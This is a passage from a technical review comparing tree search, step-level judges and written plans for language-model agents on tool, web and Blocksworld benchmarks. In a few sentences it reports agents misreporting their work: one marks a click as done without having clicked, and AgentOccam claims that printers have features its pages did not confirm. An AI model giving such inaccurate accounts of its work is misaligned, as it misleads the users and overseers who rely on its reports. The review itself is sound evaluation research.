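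LATS is expensive. It used about 173,000 tokens per correctly answered question on HotpotQA. In *Fleet of Agents*, Potamitis, Klein and colleagues (2024) reran it with GPT-3.5 on 50 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. LATS scored 66.1 out of 100 and cost $232.27, while ReAct scored 48.7 and cost $0.17. The paper's own method, which runs several agents in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones, scored 75.6 for $1.68, so much of LATS's spending was unnecessary even for a search method.

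### Long tasks with many tools

HotpotQA questions take only a few steps. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tested LATS on much longer tasks. The agent has to enter 15 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best prediction model for a dataset. It can't write code and works with a set of 61 tools for loading data, filling in missing values, creating new columns, training models and writing out predictions. A successful run takes 20 or more tool calls.

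The search can backtrack because the program stores every table and model under a name, and each branch can access only the objects created along its own path. A mistake on one branch therefore can't damage another.

The researchers compared five methods, with ten runs per competition. They measured how many runs produced a valid entry and what percentile the entry would have reached on the competition's leaderboard (higher is better). The table gives medians over the 15 competitions. The costs cover 50 runs on five of the competitions.

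| Method | GPT-4o: valid runs | GPT-4o: percentile | GPT-4.1 mini: valid runs | GPT-4.1 mini: percentile | GPT-4.1 mini: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.6 | 30% | 0 | $7.08 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.2 | 20% | 0 | $75.02 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, reward at the end | 60% | 7.1 | 10% | 0 | $12.86 |
| The same, with shaped rewards | 80% | 9.4 | 70% | 14.4 | $18.59 |
| The same, split into subtasks | 70% | 17.1 | 80% | 16.3 | $22.42 |

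LATS did better than ReAct with GPT-4o, but with the smaller model it did no better and cost over ten times as much. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which has to read the whole run so far. They infer from how the searches behaved that its scores become inconsistent as messages and results pile up, and that the search ends up favouring failed branches over successful ones. Their version of LATS also left out the score for repeated proposals and the continuation to a final answer, so outcomes had less chance to correct the judge than in the original.

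Shaped rewards use ordinary code as the judge instead of a language model. The researchers split the work into ten stages, from loading the training data to writing the submission file, and the code gives a reward when a stage is complete. In the data-cleaning stage, for example, it checks that no values are missing. Each reward counts only once per run, and only if the earlier stages are done. When a stage fails, the agent gets a message explaining why.

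The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Monte Carlo tree search that differ mainly in their rewards. With GPT-4.1 mini, shaped rewards raised the share of valid runs from 10% to 70%. The gain over LATS is harder to interpret because LATS didn't get the messages about failed stages.

The last method searches for solutions to one subtask at a time and gives the agent only the tools that subtask needs. In a test on five competitions with GPT-4.1 mini, removing the tool restriction lowered the share of valid runs from 80% to 30% and the median percentile from 21 to 0.

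Both improvements depend on people knowing in advance how such a project should go. The researchers wrote the stages, and one of them checked by hand which tools belonged to each. They didn't test a ReAct agent with the same stages and messages in its prompt.

An agent that wrote ordinary Python code instead of calling the 61 tools beat all five methods on both measures. It ran its program, read the errors and revised the code up to ten times, without any tree. The tool set had made the task harder than it needed to be, and better search recovered only part of the lost performance.

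### A search that beat simpler agents

*SPIRAL*, by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, reports a more favourable result for search guided by a language model. Its method uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan sequences of tool calls, such as checking the weather before booking a trip. One prompt proposes the next call, a second predicts what the tool would return, and a third, the critic, scores how sensible the call is. Half of each step's reward comes from the critic and half from a check that the call is valid.

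On a set of everyday tasks, SPIRAL solved 83.3% with Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 58.0% for a single chain of thought. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 97.7% and 89.7%, and with Llama 3.3 70B, 98.4% and 94.9%. Models that did worse with a single chain of thought gained more from SPIRAL. SPIRAL made more model calls than chain-of-thought prompting, but it used fewer tokens in total than a vote among three or five chains.

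SPIRAL also beat LATS, by 16 points with Llama 4 Maverick and by 3 with Qwen. Each method ran only on the tasks that a first chain-of-thought attempt had failed, and its score also counts the tasks that the first attempt solved. The scores therefore depend on knowing which first answers were wrong.

Replacing the critic's scores with uniform ones lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 points, depending on the model and the tasks. A language model's judgement can therefore help a search on short plans, though nobody measured this critic's accuracy. The experiments again lacked a re-ranking baseline, in which the critic would choose among several complete plans.

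### How well newer models judge steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, measured step-by-step judgement directly. They collected 1,000 runs by five models on tasks that included answering questions with web tools and customer service conversations from τ²-bench. Two human experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

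DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps. The experts had seen these models' labels as suggestions, which could only have raised the agreement. By the paper's counts, about 63% of all steps were labelled helpful, so a judge that called every step helpful would have scored only about 4 to 9 points below the models. Fan and colleagues found that models generally lean towards positive labels and have trouble telling harmless exploration from a mistake.

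These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 90% threshold, because choosing among three labels is harder than ranking a pair, and even the human experts agreed with each other less than 90% of the time. But the models in this test read the complete run, including what happened after each step, while a judge inside a tree search has to score a step before seeing how it turns out.

More searching doesn't necessarily make up for a weak judge. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that on GSM8K and the Game of 24, the accuracy of a search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero fell once its budget passed a moderate size. With a different rule for dividing the budget among candidates, the extra computation improved accuracy, so the judge was not the only cause of the decline. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues describe the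 same decline in searches whose judge's scores are only weakly related to correctness, and recommend re-ranking or a small vote in such cases. They consider tree search most effective where the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

### Choosing one action at a time

A much less accurate judge can be useful if the aim is only to improve on a single run of the same agent. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed four or eight possible actions at every turn, and a stronger model chose which one to carry out. The agent never goes back to try another action, so this method uses a judge as tree search does but doesn't search a tree.

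They also proved when this helps. Let $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning how much better the agent $\pi$ can expect to do if it takes that action and then carries on as usual, compared with its average choice. The agent with the judge does at least as well as the original if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \ge 0,$$

where the average runs over the states that the new agent visits and the actions that the judge selects. The judge only has to choose better than the agent's average, and it can be wrong often. Chen and colleagues' threshold is higher because it answers a harder question, whether a search beats re-ranking with the same judge.

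On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long command-line tasks, the method improved success rates by 5–10%. The researchers also found less looping over failed commands and better testing. But the judges were much stronger than the agents they guided. The two agents solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks alone, and the two judges about 82% and 88%. Even a gain of ten points would leave the weaker agent at 57%, so a user with access to either judge would do better to let it do the whole task. Bhandari and colleagues call the method closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach because of the extra computation.

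For agents that have to judge their own unfinished work, judge accuracy therefore still limits tree search. In the best available measurement, strong models from late 2025 showed around 70% agreement with experts on individual steps, and models released since then would have to be much more accurate to make long chains of such judgements reliable. Judge accuracy matters less when code can check the result. But re-ranking can use the same check, so tree search is worth the extra computation only if it finds solutions that independent attempts miss.

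Even with a perfect judge, tree search needs a way to return to an earlier state. LATS can do this on HotpotQA by restoring the earlier text, because a Wikipedia search changes nothing else. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on someone's own computer has no spare copy of the machine for trying out alternatives.

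## Websites: tree search and written plans against a simpler agent

Websites often offer no reliable way back to an earlier state, because clicks and typed text change the page and sometimes the records behind it. Researchers have still built several search agents for websites, along with agents that write elaborate plans. A much simpler agent, which got only a cleaner view of each page and a shorter list of actions, outperformed most of them.

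### WebArena and the problem of going back

WebArena, a 2023 benchmark, consists of working copies of popular kinds of website: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site for software projects and a map. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In one task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Pittsburgh, and in another it must reduce a product's price by 10%. A program checks the answer or the final state of the site. VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images. People solve 78% of the WebArena tasks and 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks.

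The agent sees a screenshot, a text outline of the page's elements, or both. It can click, type, scroll, switch tabs, go back, or stop and give an answer.

A tree search on a website explores by clicking, so it also has to undo what the clicks did. The browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position, and some actions, such as placing an order or deleting an item, can't be undone at all. If one branch deletes an item, the other branches will no longer find it.

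Researchers can reset WebArena because they run the sites themselves. An agent in a real shop has no such option.

### A search that resets the site

In 2024, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, reported what they believed to be the first gains from search on realistic web tasks. Their method is best-first search, which always continues from the most promising page found so far, wherever it lies in the tree. The search runs as follows:

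1. The program takes the page with the highest priority from a queue, and GPT-4o judges it. GPT-4o receives the task, the screenshots so far and the agent's actions, and answers that the task is complete (1 point), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failing (0). The program averages 20 such answers. With 3 answers of "complete", 10 of "on track" and 7 of "failing", the page scores 0.4.
2. If the score reaches a set threshold, or if the program has examined 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page found.
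3. Otherwise, if the page is less than five steps deep, the program samples 20 proposals for the next action and keeps the five most common ones.
4. The pages these actions lead to join the queue. Each has the score of the page it came from until its own turn comes, which saves some trips back and forth.

To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole site and repeats the recorded actions from the start.

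In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it tried several continuations after the first item, and one of them, typing a new search query, led to the second.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Both versions could take at most five actions.

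| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| WebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | 16.7 |

Koh and colleagues report GPT-4o's relative gains as 28.0% and 39.7%, which equal 4.2 and 7.5 percentage points. The limit of five actions did not lower the baseline's scores, because similar plain agents allowed up to 30 actions scored 13.1% on WebArena and 19.8% on VisualWebArena in earlier tests. The paper describes only a GPT-4o judge for the main runs, so Llama's larger relative gains probably come partly from having a stronger model choose among its actions.

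### How much the tree added to repeated runs

On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues had the plain agent attempt each task several times and used the same judge to pick the best run, a comparison that many papers on search leave out. This re-ranking raised the success rate from 24.5% to about 30%, where it levelled off at around seven runs.

A search limited to five pages used about as much computation as five complete runs and solved 32.0% of tasks. That was only four tasks more than the best re-ranking result, a difference that could easily be chance. With 20 pages, the search solved 37.0%, or 14 more tasks than re-ranking. The advantage of tree search was therefore that it kept improving with more computation after repeated runs had stopped improving.

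Searching only one step ahead, by trying five actions and judging the resulting pages, produced most of the gain. It solved 32.0% of tasks, compared with 35.0% at two steps and 37.0% at five.

The choice of judge made more difference. The full search solved 28.5% of tasks when the judge was a single answer from GPT-4o instead of the average of 20, and 43.5% when the judge was the benchmark's own checker. Even with a perfect judge, the agent failed more than half the tasks, because it never proposed the right actions or the task needed more than five actions.

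The search can make up to 20 times as many model calls as the plain agent. It also carries out every action it tries, so on a real site, exploring a branch that ends in "Place order" would place an order. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions with a classifier or site-specific rules. They also point out that this problem is worse with re-ranking, because every run must finish before the judge can compare them.

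### AgentOccam: fewer actions and shorter pages

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, left the standard loop as it was and changed only what passed between the website and the model. The model makes one call per step, and the prompt contains no worked examples. The agent has no judge and no search. The changes came in five stages:

- They removed actions that the model rarely needed or often misused, such as hovering, pressing key combinations and switching tabs. They added one for taking notes.
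- They removed scrolling and showed the model the whole page, because the agent tended to scroll up and down when it didn't know what to do.
- They shortened the page. For example, the original text outline listed "My Account" once as text and once as a link, and the new version merges the two.
- They had the model name the important elements on each page, and kept only those and their neighbours in the history.
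- They added two planning actions. "Branch" writes a new sub-plan, and "prune" gives up the current one and returns to an earlier plan. Steps that belonged to other plans drop out of the history.

These last two actions return to an earlier plan without restoring an earlier page. The model chooses them the same way it chooses a click.

With GPT-4-Turbo, AgentOccam solved 43.1% of the WebArena tasks. The table shows how the success rate rose on a smaller set of 190 tasks. Each row includes the changes above it.

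| Version | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain WebArena agent | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Fewer actions | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| No scrolling | 30.0 | 24.2 |
| Shorter pages | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Selected history | 36.8 | 32.1 |
| Planning actions (complete AgentOccam) | 44.2 | 33.7 |

Cutting the list of actions raised both models' scores by more than 11 points, the largest gain of any stage. The planning actions added 7.4 points with GPT-4-Turbo and 1.6 with Gemini.

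Planning alone probably doesn't explain the 7.4-point gain. The gain corresponds to 14 tasks, and GPT-4-Turbo used "branch" and "prune" only 15 times across the 190 tasks, so almost every use would have had to rescue a task. The agent also went back to the previous page 123 times, up from 24, so the new instructions may have made it more likely to abandon dead ends. With only 190 tasks, some of the gain may also be chance.

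AgentOccam costs more to run than the plain agent because it takes more steps and reads more at each one. On the full benchmark, it took 9.0 steps per task instead of 6.2 and read about 2,900 tokens of page content per step instead of 2,200, which is roughly twice as much reading per task.

### Do the models match?

AgentOccam scored 43.1%, more than twice the tree search's 19.2%, but AgentOccam used GPT-4-Turbo and the tree search used GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues reran only two of AgentOccam's competitors with the same model and on the same copies of the sites.

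| Agent | Model | WebArena tasks solved | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain WebArena agent | GPT-4-Turbo | 16.5% | Rerun by Yang and colleagues |
| SteP, with 14 hand-written strategies | GPT-4-Turbo | 33.3% | Rerun by Yang and colleagues |
| AgentOccam | GPT-4-Turbo | 43.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Plain agent | GPT-4o | 15.0% | Koh and colleagues |
| Best-first search | GPT-4o | 19.2% | Koh and colleagues |
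| WebPilot, with several agents and Monte Carlo tree search | GPT-4o | 37.2% | WebPilot's own paper |

The comparisons with the plain agent and SteP, which AgentOccam beat by 26.6 and 9.8 points, are therefore fair. Its lead over the search agents is harder to interpret because the models differed. The plain agents solved 15.0% of tasks with GPT-4o and 16.5% with GPT-4-Turbo, so neither model had a large advantage. Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StructuredAgent*, later ran AgentOccam with GPT-4o, and it solved 41% of 630 of the tasks. That figure isn't exactly comparable, because they left out the shop's administration pages and tasks that always failed due to errors in the sites or the checkers. Still, it makes it very unlikely that AgentOccam's lead over Koh and colleagues' search came from the model.

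AgentOccam's lead over WebPilot is less certain. Yang and colleagues report a lead of 5.9 points, but the two agents ran on different models, and the researchers could not rerun WebPilot because its developers had not released the code. Yang and colleagues also corrected some of WebArena's checkers, though they report that AgentOccam leads with the original ones too.

Adding components to AgentOccam helped little. In one version, the model listed all suitable actions at each step and a second GPT-4-Turbo call picked one, which raised the score from 43.1% to 45.7%. Adding SteP's strategies instead lowered it to 41.1%. One strategy told the agent how to find the complete list of forums, and in one task this instruction repeatedly led the agent away from a suitable forum it had already reached.

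### Searching without resetting the site

Later search agents improved on the resets. *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) splits each task into subtasks and searches for a solution to one at a time. To return to an earlier page, it loads the nearest saved web address and repeats only the actions that followed. It also records what it has already tried on each page. With GPT-4o, it solved 35.8% of the WebArena tasks and took 12.4 minutes per successful task, compared with 20.8 for Koh and colleagues' search.

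He and colleagues also tested the agent with branching turned off and the same memory, model and overall budget, and it solved 23.9% of tasks. Search added 11.9 points and raised the average time from 8.2 to 12.4 minutes. This is good evidence that search can help a web agent, but the starting point was weak, since the complete system still scored below AgentOccam, which follows a single path.

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, deal directly with actions that can't be undone. Their program treats scrolling or opening a menu as safe, because it changes only the page in the browser. An action is destructive if it changes data on the server or in the browser's storage. The program checks for destructive actions twice:

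- Before an action, it flags most button clicks and uses of the Enter key, with exceptions for buttons such as "Search" or "Back". The search tends to put off flagged actions until it has explored safer ones.
- After an action, it looks at the requests that the browser sent to the server. Requests of the type that normally only fetch data count as safe, while those that submit, change or delete data count as destructive.

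If the second check confirms that the action was destructive, the program no longer returns to any earlier page and makes the current page the new root of the tree. Only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first check turned out to be destructive, so that check errs toward flagging harmless ones.

The program also has safeguards for returning to an earlier page. It marks a page as a checkpoint if the page has its own web address and looks the same after a reload. To go back, it opens the nearest checkpoint in a separate tab and repeats the few remaining actions there, comparing each page with a stored copy. If something doesn't match, it closes the tab and the agent stays where it was. Because this avoids a full reset, the method can be used on sites that the researchers don't control. On pages that change constantly, every attempt to go back may fail, and the search then follows a single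 path.

### How much of WebOperator's gain comes from search

WebOperator solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, against 35.8% for Branch-and-Browse and 37.2% for WebPilot with the same model. The scores for the other two systems come from their original papers and the step budgets differ, although Dihan and colleagues describe the conditions as identical. WebOperator had 20 steps for the whole task, while the other two had 10 per subtask and Koh and colleagues' search had 20 per search round. This difference may have favoured the older systems, and WebOperator reached 42.7% with only 10 steps.

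WebOperator had another advantage that the step count doesn't reflect. Its prompts can include examples from a database of earlier runs that another project collected on the WebArena sites. At each step, the program finds the most similar situations in the database and shows the model what an agent did in them. This gives the model knowledge of the test sites that Koh and colleagues' agent, for example, didn't have.

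The paper's own breakdown, on 155 WebArena tasks, separates search from the rest more clearly. Each row again includes the ones above it.

| Version | Tasks solved | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Offers only actions that are possible on the current page | 49.0% | 9.2 |
| Checks each action before carrying it out | 53.6% | 8.7 |
| Several different candidate actions, with duplicates merged | 54.8% | 25.3 |
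| Simple tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Handling of destructive actions, checkpoints | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Choice of action by type as well as score | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Trial run in a separate tab before going back | 60.0% | 31.3 |

The plain agent in the first row solves 47.7% of these 155 tasks. They seem somewhat easier than the full benchmark, because the complete system solves 60.0% of them and 54.6% of all tasks. If the plain agent's score dropped by a similar amount, it would solve about 42% of the full benchmark, more than either earlier search agent. About a third of WebOperator's 17-to-19-point lead over those systems would then come from the plain agent, without any added checks or search.

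In the table, the action checks, such as confirming that a button exists and isn't disabled before the agent clicks it, raised the score by 5.8 points and slightly reduced the number of proposed actions. With a simple tree search added, the agent completed five fewer tasks. The search improved the score only after the researchers added rules for choosing among action types. The complete search scored 5.2 points (eight tasks) above the best version without a tree and 6.5 points (ten tasks) above the single-path agent with action checks.

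On 155 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither the gain from action checks nor the gain from search is certain. However, the full search takes much more computation than the checks. It proposes 3.6 times as many actions as the single-path agent, and a model also has to score them. With the same computation, the single-path agent could have tried each task three times and had that model choose a run, but Dihan and colleagues didn't test this.

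### Plans for tasks that a plain agent never solved

A written plan takes far less computation than a search and doesn't require backtracking. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested whether plans make new tasks solvable and whether the format of the plan matters. They first ran an agent without a planner on 381 WebArena tasks, with five models attempting each task five times. All 25 attempts failed on 158 tasks, which the researchers classified as hard.

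In their main design, a planner writes a fixed plan from the task and a screenshot of the first page, and an executor then takes up to 30 actions. They compared four plan formats: a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of conditions that must hold at the end, pseudocode and a short narrative. They tested each format with all nine pairings of three models as planner and executor, which gives 36 set-ups. In three more set-ups, a single agent rewrote its own plan at every step. Each set-up ran five times.

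Between them, the 39 set-ups solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks, or 28%. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that planning lets agents complete tasks they otherwise could not, and that any success on this set comes from the added planning.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the pooled figure, because the planning agents had $39 \times 5 = 195$ attempts at each task and the plain agent had only 25. If the plain agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the task counts as hard with probability $(1-p)^{25}$. By the best-of-n formula, 195 more attempts without a plan would succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^{195}$.

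| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the task counts as hard | Chance of at least one success in 195 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 62% |
| 1% | 78% | 86% |
| 2% | 60% | 98% |

A task that the plain agent solves once in a hundred attempts would probably land in the hard set, and 195 more attempts without any planning would probably solve it. Many of the 45 tasks could be of this kind. The number of unsolved tasks fell from 188 after one attempt per model to 158 after five, which suggests the same, and Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that more runs would probably shrink the set further. They also report confidence intervals that stay above zero for every set-up, but the relevant comparison is with more plain attempts, which would also score above zero.

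Comparing a single set-up with the plain agent is fairer, since each set-up had only five attempts per task. The best one, with GPT-4.1 mini as planner and Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, used a list of subgoals and solved 17 hard tasks (10.7%) at least once. The median set-up solved eight. Each additional round of five attempts by the plain agent had solved 7.5 new tasks on average, and a further round would probably solve fewer because the easier tasks were already solved. A typical plan may therefore have done little better than trying again. The best set-up looks better, but it is also the highest of 39 results.

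The rate of repeated success is better evidence that plans help. The best set-up solved 17 tasks at least once in five runs, and it succeeded in 47% of its runs on those tasks. If these had been lucky successes on tasks with a small chance of success, the figure would be a little over 20%, because a task needs at least one success in five runs to count. Plans therefore probably made some tasks much easier. However, the executor ran with its randomness turned off, so similar plans would lead to nearly identical runs, which weakens this evidence.

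No format was best overall. GPT-4.1 mini did well as an executor with narratives, Qwen 2.5 VL with checklists and Gemini with several formats, but many of these differences amount to two to six tasks out of 158.

The agent that rewrote its plan at every step sometimes lost track of it. When asked to reduce a price by 10%, it worked out the correct price and typed it in. It then reduced the price again instead of saving, and kept doing so until it ran out of steps. On another task, it marked "Click the Go button" as done without having clicked it, then spent its remaining steps waiting for the results. A fixed plan written by a separate call avoided some of these errors.

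### Plans as AND/OR trees

StructuredAgent, Lobo and colleagues' system, keeps the plan in a program outside the model and revises it as the agent works. The plan is a tree with three kinds of node. An AND node succeeds only if all its children succeed, an OR node succeeds as soon as one child does, and an action node is a single browser step. The program selects the next node and calls the model only for limited jobs, such as splitting a node into smaller ones, checking whether a goal is complete or repairing a failed part of the plan.

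For example, the task might be to find a vegan chocolate brownie recipe with a rating of at least 4. The root is an AND node with three children in order: search for the recipe, select one and note it down. The second child becomes an OR node with two candidate recipes. If the first candidate fits, the program skips the other. If neither fits, the program drops the step of noting the recipe, passes the failure up to the root and prompts the model to repair the plan there.

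On the 630 WebArena tasks, StructuredAgent solved 53%, AgentOccam 46%, and a flat Claude agent that keeps its full action history 31%. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 7-point gain from the plan tree does not come from a difference in models. AgentOccam's 15-point lead over the flat agent is about twice as large.

StructuredAgent's gain came from different sites on different sets of tasks. Its overall gain came mostly from the shopping tasks (53% against 38%) and the forum tasks (73% against 60%), while the two agents were about level on the GitLab tasks. On a separate set of 255 hard WebArena tasks with corrected checkers, StructuredAgent led by 35.7% to 27.8%, but there the largest gain was on GitLab and there was hardly any on shopping.

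With the open model Kimi-K2, StructuredAgent solved 40.1% of 281 tasks and AgentOccam solved 39.9%, a difference of about one task. Lobo and colleagues attribute the small gap to Kimi-K2's weaker planning, which would make its trees less useful. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and 281 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points.

They also wrote 60 hard shopping tasks, such as recommending three wireless printers under $150 that support two specific features. On these and 40 easier Amazon tasks from an existing benchmark, StructuredAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 10 points when three language models graded the answers. A human annotator who graded the 60 hard tasks found almost no difference, with StructuredAgent completing 34 (56.7%) and AgentOccam 33 (55.0%).

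The annotator may have been too lenient with AgentOccam. In the printer task, AgentOccam claimed that all three of its printers had both features, although the pages it visited confirmed this for only one, and the annotator accepted the answer. StructuredAgent said that none of its printers met every requirement, and the annotator marked its answer as a failure. The human grades come from one annotator and separate the two agents by one task, so they neither confirm nor refute the 10-point lead.

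Lobo and colleagues tested which part of the tree mattered by switching off plan repair, OR nodes or both in an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these web agents ran on a newer model, so how much a plan tree adds to the strongest models of late 2026 is untested. The table gives the success rates according to two grading models.

| Version | Easy tasks, Gemini grades | Easy tasks, Opus grades | Hard tasks, Gemini grades | Hard tasks, Opus grades | Browser steps on hard tasks |
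|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and OR nodes | 68.3 | 67.5 | 38.3 | 14.5 | 43 |
| Repair only | 75.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 46 |
| OR nodes only | 65.0 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Neither | 60.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 12 |

Repair clearly improved results on the hard tasks. Gemini's grades were more than twice as high with both mechanisms as with neither. The OR nodes made no reliable difference, although the paper concludes that both mechanisms contribute. The model created fewer than one OR node per task on average, so the agent seldom had a stored alternative to fall back on.

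The full version's score on the hard tasks also depends on the grader, at 38.3% with Gemini and 14.5% with Opus. Repair helps under both graders, which is the safer finding.

The versions with repair also ran longer. They took 43 to 46 browser steps on a hard task, while those without it took 11 or 12 because a failed node usually ended the attempt. Some of the gain may therefore come from having about four times as many steps, rather than from the tree. A fair test would give a flat agent 45 steps and tell it to try another approach whenever something fails, but Lobo and colleagues didn't run one.

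## Blocksworld and competition planning problems: models alone and with outside help

A program can check any answer to a classical planning problem exactly, whereas graders of the shopping tasks disagreed about whether an agent had found the right printers. The rules of such a problem are also complete, and a solver can explore any sequence of moves without consequences. Researchers have therefore used these problems to test whether language models can plan without help, and which kinds of help improve their results.

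### A problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of facts. In the starting state of the earlier three-block example, C is on A, A and B are on the table, nothing is on B or C, and the robot's hand is empty. The goal is also a list of facts, in this case that A is on B and B is on C.

Planning researchers call this kind of problem Blocksworld. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it as a standard test of planning for language models. Each of its four actions has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it changes.

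| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |

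The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. To check it, a program starts from the first state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final state with the goal. If a plan stacked A on B too early and then tried to pick up B, the program would stop there because A is on B.

GPT-4 made this type of mistake in an example from the LLM+P paper by Liu and colleagues. While rearranging five blocks, it put block 3 on block 5, and two moves later it tried to put block 2 on block 5 as well.

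Checking a Blocksworld plan takes a single pass through its steps. Finding one can take much longer, because three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have about 59 million. However, putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works, even if it often wastes moves. A model that knows this method needs to track the blocks' positions accurately more than it needs to search.

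### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released the PlanBench benchmark in 2022 and has since tested new models on 600 of its Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 actions. A second set, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same problems with the names of the actions and facts disguised.

A week after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) compared it with ten ordinary models and Fast Downward, a classical planner, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The table gives the percentage of problems solved by some of these systems, with no worked example in the prompt.

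| Solver | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | $0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 | $0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | $42.12 |
| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 | almost nothing |

Llama's 62.6% was the best score of any ordinary model. No ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised problems, with or without an example. When the researchers added a key to the prompt that translated the disguised names back, GPT-4 still solved only 10%.

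A worked example didn't reliably help with the ordinary names either. It lowered Llama's score from 62.6% to 47.3% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 40.1% to 23%, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about three points.

The o1-preview model was a large improvement but had clear limits. It solved 37.3% of the problems when the researchers replaced the names with random strings. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 actions, it solved 26 (23.6%), mostly shorter ones. The researchers also changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could work. The model identified 27 of these as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

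Fast Downward took 0.265 seconds per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on Blocksworld and 83 on the disguised version.

### Translating the problem for a planner

LLM+P is one way to get the planner's reliability from an English description. The model writes only the problem file, and the planner solves it. Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P in 2023 with GPT-4 on 20 problems from each of seven domains. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 alone found a valid plan for 30% of the problems when its prompt contained a solved example, and LLM+P solved 90%.

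Tree of Thoughts found a valid plan for one of 20 problems. It made so many model calls that it reached the 200-second limit on most problems, so the score doesn't show what a longer search would achieve. GPT-4 ranked partial plans reasonably well, but often failed to determine whether a plan had reached the goal.

LLM+P depends on its prompt as well. Without a sample translation, it solved no problems in any of the seven domains. Even with one, it solved none of the problems about painting floor tiles, where the problem files it wrote could leave out which tiles were connected.

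Newer models translate more reliably. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. The remaining errors are hard to spot because a planner given a solvable but wrong problem returns a valid plan for it.

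### A checker that returns errors

Kambhampati's group prefers a design it calls LLM-Modulo, in which the model does the planning and a separate program checks the result:

1. The model writes a complete plan.
2. The checker runs through it, as in the three-block example.
3. If an action is impossible or the plan misses the goal, the program adds this feedback to the prompt and asks for another plan.
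4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The group applied this to o1-preview in a follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). On the 110 larger Blocksworld problems, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds. The total cost rose from $52.12 to $139.36, but the cost per solved problem fell from about $2.00 to $1.29.

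Part of this gain comes from trying again with a perfect checker. Eight independent tries, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve at most 88% of the problems, so the error messages probably contributed too. Because Valmeekam and colleagues compared the loop with a single attempt, their data can't separate the two effects precisely.

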